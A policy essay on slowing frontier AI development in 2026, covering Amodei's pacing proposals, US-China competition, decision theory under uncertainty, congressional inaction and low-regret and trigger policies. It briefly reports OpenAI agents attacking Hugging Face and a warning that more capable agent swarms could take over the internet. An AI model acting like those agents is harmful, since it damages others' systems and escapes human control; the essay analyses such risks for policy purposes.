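The leader could instead slow itself. An open letter in July 2026 was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei (2026) took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and he thought a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to 12 months.

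He had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, he argued, whereas the current ones show them both what works and what goes wrong. He believed that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work among their staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
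3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The second step would need the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, which normally forbids such agreements between competitors. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compared to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Qubit reports that he made the whole plan conditional on the slowdown going no further than the American lead allows, so he treats chip controls and measures against copying as part of it.

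On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed rules on risk assessment, testing and outside evaluators, and two direct limits on speed. The first would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The second would let a regulator block the training or use of models whose capabilities had passed a certain level without matching safeguards.

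Anthropic also acted on its own by postponing the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and adopting a 14-day waiting period. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

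On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would rise in steps, and a company would need adequate safeguards before each one. OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. UA.News points out that the statement does not give governments a clear role or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to The Decoder, however, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in an earlier post for an international body that could slow frontier development.

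In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He assumes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it begins to improve itself, so the waits would add 84 days in total. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time he asked for in September. But he thinks the United States leads by six to 12 months, so a purely American rule could use up the whole lead over six generations unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

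### Who objects, and why?

Trump rejected the September call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules, InfoCom reports. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They would align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones, give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and require ways to check where exported chips are.

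Chinese state media objected to the same combination. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper that Alberto quotes, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some basis, since Amodei's plan asks China to accept limits while Washington keeps the controls that hold China back. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He argues that Washington must therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down.

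The central difficulty with pacing is that chip controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but make China less willing to slow down as well. The United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits on Chinese development, which would give China a reason to sign. It would then need to verify those limits, and the technical means for that are not ready. The additional chips would also help China race if the deal broke down.

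Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that suit it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that leading companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, UA.News reports. One disputed point was whether the federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that AI companies are seeking rules to benefit themselves, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public.

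Whether a law protected incumbents would depend on its details. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not start-ups. An antitrust exemption is riskier, because competitors allowed to agree to slow down might also agree, in effect, to stop competing for customers. Congress could confine the exemption to safety and let an agency set the limits, though Le Pogam objects that nobody would supervise the officials either.

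Self-interest also gives the companies reasons not to slow down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes a prisoner's dilemma in which no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. AI shares fell after the September calls for restraint. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and its new investors will expect growth. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Voluntary restraint by one company can give it more time for safety work, but does little to slow frontier development as a whole.

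### What would a slowdown cost?

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at normal speed, and halves its speed for a year. It makes six months of progress in that time. What remains of its lead depends on the follower:

| Follower's speed | Follower's progress in the year | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 months | None |
| Three-quarters | 9 months | 3 months |
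| Half | 6 months | 6 months |

A follower that does all its own work keeps going at full speed and catches up. One that depends on the leader's work will have less to copy and may slow down. At three-quarters speed, it would need two years to catch up instead of one.

If IFP's estimate is right, three-quarters of full speed is a reasonable guess for China's pace. Without copying, China would be 13 months behind the American companies, and copying closes about half that gap. If copying always closes half the gap, China's speed is the average of its speed without copying and the American companies' speed. When the American companies drop to half speed and China's own work continues at full speed, that average is three-quarters. This goes beyond IFP's estimate, which covers the gain from copying at one moment and not how that gain would change in a slowdown.

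The benefit might also come late, because a follower six months behind can still learn from six months of the leader's earlier work. If it stayed at full speed until it had used up that work and then dropped to three-quarters speed, it would make 10.5 months of progress in the year, and the leader's lead would shrink to 1.5 months.

A government could easily misread the result if it relied on an index that compares release dates. In the three-quarters case, the leader has lost half its lead in capability by the end of the year. The index would still show a six-month gap, because the leader has been moving so slowly that it passed the follower's current level six months earlier.

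**Limits on inputs.** One way to slow American companies is to restrict the computing power they use for development. ChinaTalk concludes that this would take away much of the American lead but probably not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power. By a rough calculation from IFP's figures, halving American computing power would reduce the advantage from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead without copying from 13 months to just under ten. With copying, the lead would fall from 6.5 months to between three and five, depending on whether the gain from copying shrank along with the gap. Cutting computing power to a quarter of its current level could eliminate the lead if the gain from copying did not shrink.

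These figures support ChinaTalk's conclusion for a moderate, temporary cut, but less well for a limit on using AI to do AI research. If automation makes research many times faster, a country that forbids it loses far more than a few months, and a follower that caught up and ignored the rule could pull ahead quickly. A limit on automated research therefore depends more on Chinese participation than a limit on chips does.

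**Delayed releases.** American companies could instead keep developing at full speed but test their models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. In the halfway model, a six-month delay would eventually widen the true gap from 6.5 months to 9.5. But the gap between released models, which is the one the public sees, would narrow to 3.5 months, and American companies might lose some customers.

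The delay would give defenders more time to prepare for a new model's abilities, such as by fixing weaknesses it had found. It would not reduce dangers inside the company, where the unreleased model would already be in use, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would also give thieves more time to steal the model before its release.

Better defences against distillation would give the leader a larger lead, but a slowdown would use it up faster, because a follower relying on its own work would not slow down with the leader. If all copying stopped and the gap had time to widen to 13 months, the United States could work at half speed for a year and still be seven months ahead, about where it is now. Nobody expects to stop all copying, but the example shows why Amodei wants action against it before a slowdown.

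### How do the stakes change the answer?

If AI is an ordinary technology, losing half of a seven-month lead would hardly matter to national security. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter so much. Slowing an ordinary technology would mostly delay useful products. Chip controls would still have some military value, but the government would have to weigh that against lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

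If a lead brings lasting power, the same few months could be decisive. Controls on chips and copying then matter much more. A unilateral slowdown is most dangerous just before AI begins to speed up its own development, because a follower could then overtake the leader for good. The leader could still accept delays early on, while it had months to spare. It would also have to expect its rival to consider sabotage.

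If haste endangers everyone, the leader's restraint is useful even when the follower keeps racing, because the most advanced system creates the greatest danger. On the figures above, a leader six months ahead that halved its speed would have one year before a racing follower caught up, and two if the follower slowed to three-quarters speed. Controls on chips and copying can lengthen that period. After that, the follower's speed determines how fast the most advanced systems improve, so the leader needs to have used the time to make its own systems safer and to reach an agreement with the rival it has been holding back.

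## Why does uncertainty lead to inaction?

A government's lead in AI development shrinks while it deliberates, so if it plans to use part of that lead to improve safety, it has to decide early, when it knows least about the stakes. Most governments put such decisions off. Sometimes they are right to wait, but at other times the delay has less to do with the evidence than with who would be blamed for a mistake, who has the authority to act, and who benefits from doubt.

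### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what decision-makers gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in 1974, using the example of a natural area that people could develop later but could not restore after building on it. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies, which often benefit from postponing an irreversible investment, even one that already looks profitable. A safety rule resembles such an investment if it drives away companies that never return.

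Suppose a rule costs a country 10, which it can never recover, and is worth 30 if the danger is real. The government puts the chance of that at 40 per cent. Its choices are then worth:

- acting now: 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2
- waiting a year to learn the truth: 0.4 × (30 − 10) = 8

Waiting is worth more because the government pays for the rule only if it turns out to need it. But after the delay it might be too late for the rule to work, for example because a dangerous system has already spread. If *d* is the chance of that, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − *d*), so it is still the better choice unless *d* is above 75 per cent.

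*d* is easy to underestimate. Acting too late matters only if the danger is real, so *d* should be the probability of acting too late given that it is. If AI is dangerous because it speeds up its own development, a government that needs the rule will be too late if it waits a year.

The year also has to teach the government something:

| Evidence after a year | Value of waiting if the option stays open | Waiting wins unless *d* is above |
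|---|---|---|
| Settles the question | 8 | 75% |
| Points the right way 80% of the time | 5.2 | 62% |
| Points the right way 60% of the time | 2.4 | 17% |
| Teaches nothing | 2 | Waiting never wins |

The case for waiting is also weaker if the country can undo the rule. If it could recover 6 of the 10 by repealing the rule once the danger turned out not to be real, acting now would be worth 5.6, and waiting would be better only if *d* were below 30 per cent.

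People who want to restrain AI can use the same argument. In Arrow and Fisher's example, developing the land was irreversible, so uncertainty was a reason to hold back. Publishing an AI model is also irreversible, because the company cannot recall the copies. Option value therefore favours delaying a rule only when the rule is harder to undo than the harm it would prevent.

### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

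Waiting for proof can be sensible for one government but still ruin cooperation between several. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had laboratory players decide how much to contribute towards avoiding a catastrophe that would hurt everyone if their total contributions fell short of a threshold. Players who knew the threshold were almost certain to cooperate, even when they didn't know how much they would lose by missing it. When they were uncertain where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation collapsed.

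In a hypothetical example, ten countries can each buy units of restraint for 1 apiece. If the total falls short of the threshold, every country loses 20.

- **Everything known.** The threshold is 100, and nine countries have bought 10 units each. The tenth pays 10 to avoid losing 20, so it does its share.
- **Unknown loss.** The loss could be anything from 10 to 30. The average is still 20, so the tenth country makes the same choice.
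- **Unknown threshold.** The threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, one more unit cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 0.2 to the country that pays 1 for it. The ten countries together gain 2 from the unit, but each prefers to leave the expense to the others.

When the threshold for disaster is known, the last country's contribution decides whether disaster happens. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that if avoiding the threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". This enforcement fails when the threshold is unknown, because the last country's contribution then shifts the odds of disaster only a little.

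Restraint can still be worthwhile when there is a little uncertainty. In the example, if the threshold lies between 90 and 110, each unit cuts the risk by five percentage points, and restraint exactly breaks even. It is worthwhile if the range is narrower than that, but not if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether people behave so differently on either side of such a dividing line, and the results strongly supported the prediction. Barrett told Climate Central, a research and news organisation, that in the case of the climate, scientists would have to reduce the uncertainty almost to zero, and that they never will.

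Uncertainty about the threshold also makes pledges less reliable. Groups that knew the threshold mostly contributed what they had proposed and pledged. Groups that did not know it pledged less than they had proposed, then contributed less than they had pledged. Other experimenters found that cooperation suffered most when players did not even know the odds, although it helped if some players signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

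No one knows at what level of capability people would lose control of AI, so each developer can believe that its own next model is safe. If the dangerous level is equally likely to lie at any of the next ten generations of models, building the next one carries a 10 per cent risk, which everyone shares even though the developer gets most of the profit.

The comparison with climate has limits. If each country in the example stood to lose 100 instead of 20, a unit of restraint would be worthwhile even with the wide range of 50 to 150. A government convinced that AI could kill everyone might therefore hold back without knowing where the danger starts. The AI race also has two main competitors, and each would bear a larger share of a disaster than one country among ten, which makes restraint more worthwhile. An unknown threshold hurts cooperation most when governments expect a disaster to be serious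 but survivable. For those governments, tests that narrow down where the danger begins should do more for cooperation than further warnings about how bad it would be.

### Acting too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which followed from the Bletchley summit, calls the government's problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the danger arrives, or unable to reduce it. In the worked example, the government chooses between paying 10 for certain and accepting the chance *d* of being too late.

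David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. AI already shows signs of the second stage. After the executives' call for a slowdown in September 2026, shares fell because slower development might reduce demand for chips and data-centre materials, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026).

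Collingridge assumed that knowledge improves with time, but this may not hold for AI. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, said models are getting harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, a government that waits could lose both control and understanding.

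Late regulation can still work. Governments began to regulate car emissions and seat belts decades after cars had become common, and the industry survived. They could do so because each accident was limited and people could learn from it. The attack on Hugging Face was a limited accident of this kind, but after a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

### Blame, divided authority and doubt

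Politicians do not weigh a country's costs and benefits as in the worked example. Voters know whom to blame if a rule drives companies abroad, but few people notice if it prevents a disaster. Suppose a minister takes the blame for the full cost of 10 but gets credit for only a third of the benefit of 30. The credit only equals the blame, so she gains nothing by acting, even with proof that the danger is real.

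Fear of blame can also push governments to act. People harmed by a drug that a regulator approved are easier to identify than patients who died waiting for a good one, so drug regulators have reason to be strict. AI incidents have begun to make government inaction visible too. In September 2026, Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, compared American AI policy to driving on a dark, wet road with the headlights off and suggested that Trump had "nodded off".

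Divided authority causes delay even among people who want to act. In a legislature of 100, for example, 35 members might want a national safety law that overrides state laws, 30 might want one that leaves state laws alone, and 35 might want no law. Although 65 members want a law, neither version can pass if each group of supporters would rather have no law than the other group's version. Clear evidence that one version worked better might win over some of the other's supporters, but without it each group can keep its first preference.

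Some people also have an interest in keeping the evidence unclear. A 1969 tobacco company memo called doubt the company's product, because doubt about the link between smoking and disease was enough to hold off regulation. AI companies differ in that several of their leaders publicly warn about what they are building. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that these companies know the most about their systems and also have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. Officials who distrust the companies can dismiss their reassurances as salesmanship and their warnings as bids for favourable rules, which leaves few trusted sources of information.

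### The US federal response in 2026

Congress passed no general safety law for frontier AI between July and early December 2026, despite strong warnings. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the heads of three leading companies called for slower development in September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that the House was due to begin a recess that same week and return in early November, and that some Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members passed safeguards.

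Republican leaders were unwilling to rush AI regulation. Johnson said that if Congress did so, "we will lose the race to China", according to WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, saw no bill ready for a vote, and that several senators said their party had not discussed the subject in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

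Members had plenty of bills to choose from:

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and override state laws on AI development for three years | Trahan was rewriting it in November and might go on without Obernolte |
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Too little support for a vote in September |
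| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Too little support for a vote in September |
| Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Build on their earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability | Text not yet public in September |
| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence for good, and pause advanced AI until a regulator has set safety rules | Announced before mid-September |

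The FRONTIER Act shows how a dispute over authority can hold up a bill with support from both parties. Some Democrats and safety campaigners disliked it because it would override state laws. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not accepted her changes and still hoped to pass the summer version before the new Congress met on 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

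Trump's own position shifted. On 13 September he said "we can put guardrails" but that "negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. The next day he called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX" (MeriTalk, *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*) and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the end of the month he had signed a voluntary accord with the companies. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" but that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). A day later he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi because super intelligence "may be too super" (quoted by KJZZ).

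The midterm elections on 3 November gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A month after the election, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law could include.

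### Was uncertainty the reason?

Congress did not act as if it was waiting to learn more about AI. If it had been, it would have had good reason to pay for information first, but neither of two bills that would have supported testing had become law by early December. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have done little beyond having models tested. The FRONTIER Act would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, Vedomosti reports, a tiny sum compared with what companies spend on AI. The government was still learning something, since Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally.

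Trump called the danger a hoax and Johnson called the industry's fears overstated, so they did not cite uncertainty either. Other motives explain their position better, though none explains it fully.

The conviction that the race must be won fits Johnson's positions well. He opposed a moratorium because it would cost the United States its edge over China, and he supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. It fits Trump's less well, because by May 2026 his Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had been shipped. Trump did have a competitive argument for selling, which was that China would make its own chips if it could not buy American ones.

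**Commercial interest.** Trump predicted in September that AI and data centres could do more for the economy than oil or the internet, and wrote, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" Abiri blames the companies and politicians who benefit from the case for deregulation, as well as a public that is ready to see competition everywhere. His explanation of the public's role looked weaker by September 2026, since 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. The companies were also no longer united against rules. David Sacks replied that they had selfish reasons to slow down too, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

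**Opposition to regulation.** In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which never took effect. The vote came more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so doubts about how to respond to that attack cannot explain the vote. Yet the administration intervened drastically in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Trump boasted of his "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He seems to object less to controlling AI than to laws that would limit his own discretion or slow the whole industry.

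Uncertainty probably had more influence on legislators who did want a law. They disagreed about whether to test models, publish safety plans, require kill switches or ban superintelligence, and nobody could prove which would work. Uncertainty also protected the leaders' other motives from challenge, because no evidence could show that China would not pull ahead during a delay.

The new Congress will help distinguish between these explanations. Safety bills should soon pass both chambers if Republican leaders were the main obstacle, but will stall under Democratic leaders too if the main obstacle was disagreement about remedies. Early signs of such disagreement have appeared. Lau and colleagues, citing the news outlet Semafor, report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI in November to protect their committees' authority. Even a united Democratic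 party would need help, because it will have 56 of the 60 votes usually required to end debate in the Senate, and at least 259 of the 290 that the House would need to override a presidential veto if every member voted.

### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government announced that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. By autumn 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Labour had won a majority of more than 150 seats and could have passed a short bill quickly, so divided authority is a poor explanation for the delay. Ministers did not lack expertise either, since they could draw on the AI Security Institute.

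The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June, it reported, they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Their doubts were therefore at least partly about Washington's reaction and the effect on investment. A middle-sized state has more reason to worry about this than the United States, because the companies it wants to regulate are mostly foreign and can release their products elsewhere first. Combining safety with copyright, an issue that divides technology companies from writers and musicians, also meant a dispute over one could delay both.

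### When uncertainty leads to overbuilding

Uncertainty about a rival often leads governments to act. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. His administration kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that the lead did not exist, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He still defended the original decision, because in 1961 the Soviet Union could have built a much larger force and American officials did not know whether it would.

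A calculation shows how a careful planner can overbuild. Suppose an air force thinks its rival will have anything from 0 to 500 missiles, with every number equally likely, and considers having one missile too few nine times as bad as having one too many. Its best choice is to build 450, although it expects the rival to have only 250. The rival, seeing 450 missiles, may build more than it had planned. If satellite pictures cut the range to between 0 and 50, the air force should build 45.

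Governments under uncertainty tend to guard against the mistake they fear most. In 1961 that was having too few missiles. For many American politicians in 2026 it was falling behind China, so uncertainty delayed rules on American developers but not measures against China, even though China's intentions are at least as hard to establish as the dangers of the next AI model. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips in November, and Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed further chip controls.

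### When is waiting right?

Waiting makes sense when an answer is likely soon, little can go wrong in the meantime and the measure would be hard to undo. A national law that overrides state AI laws for three years is a good candidate for delay if its own safety rules are weak, because it would stop states from testing stronger ones. Governments can also postpone a final decision on a binding speed limit for both countries, but not the research needed to verify one.

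It also makes sense to wait before starting a crash programme to build superintelligence. Such a programme could provoke a rival into starting its own, and cancelling the first programme later would not undo that. A government that fears a lasting Chinese advantage would see delay as riskier, but while it waited it could watch for signs that China was catching up and protect its existing models from theft.

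The argument for waiting is much weaker for incident reporting and testing. These measures cost little, governments can change them later, and without them governments would learn less during the year of waiting. The argument is weakest when the open question is whether people can control an AI system far more capable than themselves, because conclusive evidence may come only from the disaster a government hoped to avoid.

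## How can a government act before the stakes are clear?

A government that decides not to wait for proof must choose between policies whose value depends on which of the three stakes cases is true. It can weigh each case by its probability, limit how bad its worst mistake could be, or look for a plan that would be acceptable in all three cases. These rules can lead to different policies.

### Three rules for choosing

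In the following invented example, a government has four options. It can accelerate frontier development as much as possible, or wait and change nothing. It can prepare by paying for testing, defences and verification research without yet slowing its developers. Or it can restrict now by imposing strict limits, whether or not its rival does the same. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the country would do.

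| Policy | Ordinary technology | Lasting advantage | Shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Prepare | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| Restrict now | 60 | 20 | 90 |

The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, calculated by multiplying its score in each case by the probability of that case and adding the results. If the probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, preparing is worth 86, accelerating 82, waiting 77 and restricting 51. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent, accelerating is worth 82 however the rest is divided, but preparing loses value as lasting advantage becomes more likely. Accelerating becomes better than preparing once the chance of lasting advantage exceeds 50 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is above about 21 per cent, preparing is better however likely lasting advantage is. The rule's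 weakness is that nobody has reliable probabilities.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing a policy without knowing the probability of each case. A policy's regret in a given case is the gap between its score and the best score available in that case. The government chooses the policy whose largest regret across all cases is smallest.

| Policy | Ordinary technology | Lasting advantage | Shared catastrophe | Maximum regret |
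|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Prepare | 5 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Restrict now | 40 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Preparing has by far the lowest maximum regret, although it is not the best policy in any of the three cases. But if preparation comes too late and its score in a catastrophe falls from 65 to 25, its maximum regret rises to 65, hardly better than waiting or restricting. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, accelerating would then have the highest expected value once the chance of lasting advantage exceeded 30 per cent, rather than 50.

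Another defect of the regret rule is that removing one option can change how the others rank. Suppose preparation comes too late, and the government drops "restrict now" from the comparison because the legislature would never pass strict limits. The best available score in a catastrophe is then only 25, so the maximum regret of accelerating falls from 80 to 15, the same as for preparing. Accelerating moves from last place to joint first, although it is no safer than before.

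Robust planning means setting a minimum score and looking for a policy that reaches it across many possible futures. With a minimum of 50, only preparing passes. A planner would then change the assumptions to find out when the policy fails. Here, preparing fails if its score in a catastrophe drops below 50, which is a reason to work on making preparations faster. The minimum is a political judgement, however, and no policy would pass if the government set it at 70.

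### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality*, by the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026), describes in detail how governments could prepare. It recommends that they avoid strict rules for now while building the ability to write good ones later. The argument assumes that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can foresee how, and that a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight. It also assumes that the institutions to provide this oversight take years to build, and anyone who rejects that assumption could reasonably wait to prepare.

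Their main proposals for the United States are:

- Developers of the most capable models would publish their safety plans and send more sensitive information to a federal agency in confidence. Independent audits would follow.
- Employees could report serious dangers to the government without fear of dismissal, even if nobody had broken a law.
- An agency would define which models the rules cover, so that the definition could change without a new law.
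- Congress would give the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, a legal mandate and more money.
- The government would set security standards for protecting model weights and could require companies to meet them to win federal contracts.
- Agencies would hire faster and pay more, perhaps with a reserve of outside experts to call on in an emergency.
- Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided on a federal approach.

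A definition that relies on a cost threshold may need to change, because the threshold can go out of date very quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying R1. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the two amounts are only loosely comparable.

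The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth paying for, given what is at stake. This is of limited help because resources other than money are also scarce. Two programmes that need the same engineers compete however large their budgets are, so a government still has to choose which to do first.

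### Are low-regret measures as cheap as they look?

In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out a longer list for the Institute for Progress, the think tank that estimated the American lead from computing power. They are mainly concerned about AI taking over AI research. Each measure is supposed to pass five tests:

1. It targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
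2. It does not noticeably slow the spread of existing AI.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
4. It does not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

Several of the measures have costs beyond the sums in the proposal.

| Measure | Cost given | What the figure leaves out |
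|---|---|---|
| Expand CAISI to 184 staff | $84 million a year | The difficulty of hiring people whom AI companies also want |
| An early-warning system for new pathogens | $80 million a year | Little, since it would also detect natural outbreaks |
| A highly secure government data centre | $37–50 million for a trial version | A full-scale version at $277–345 million |
| A test cluster for verification technology | Perhaps tens of millions of dollars | A shortage of experts, with barely 50 people in the field worldwide |
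| Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | None | Lost sales, Chinese retaliation and harder talks |
| A fund for power lines and other grid equipment | $15–25 billion over five years, from data-centre developers | The danger of speeding up frontier development |

CAISI's proposed budget is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. That is roughly $457,000 per employee, which has to cover computing and outside contracts as well as salaries. The centre's roles would also conflict. Fist and colleagues want it to fund some of the companies' safety work as well as evaluate their models, and an agency that funds a safety team may be slow to report that the team has failed.

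Confidential reporting has a similar hidden drawback. Winter and Bullock say a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The email would cost almost nothing, and the companies already run many of the tests it would describe. But the government would hold a file on the weaknesses of every leading developer and would have to protect it from foreign spies.

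The verification programme is more plausibly low-regret. Its most ambitious part is a contest in which companies or national testing institutes each receive a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements about how to use it. They win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that someone else has broken one. Most technical checks have not been tested against opponents trying to beat them, so even discouraging results would be useful. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, the government would have wasted fairly little money.

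Chip controls are harder to fit on the list. Fist and colleagues estimate that tighter controls, along with action against theft and copying, could extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. That would allow more time for safety work and give Washington more to bargain with. But if a lead brings lasting power, the prospect of falling two years behind could make China race harder or consider sabotage. Fist and colleagues also propose building data centres faster, which makes sense if the greater danger is losing the lead to China, but the extra computing power could make things worse if the greater danger is a shared catastrophe.

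One proposal is for CAISI to set thresholds for unacceptable risk. If one were crossed, officials would consider moving researchers and chips from automated AI research to safety work. But the proposal does not include advance commitments by the government or companies, so officials would still have to argue about what to do when a warning sign appeared.

### How does a trigger policy work?

A government can adopt a trigger policy, which sets out in advance what a dangerous capability would require. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea for AI companies in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, its development or release must wait until specified safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can support the same commitment, because those who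 expect it soon also expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come expect to pay for little more than testing.

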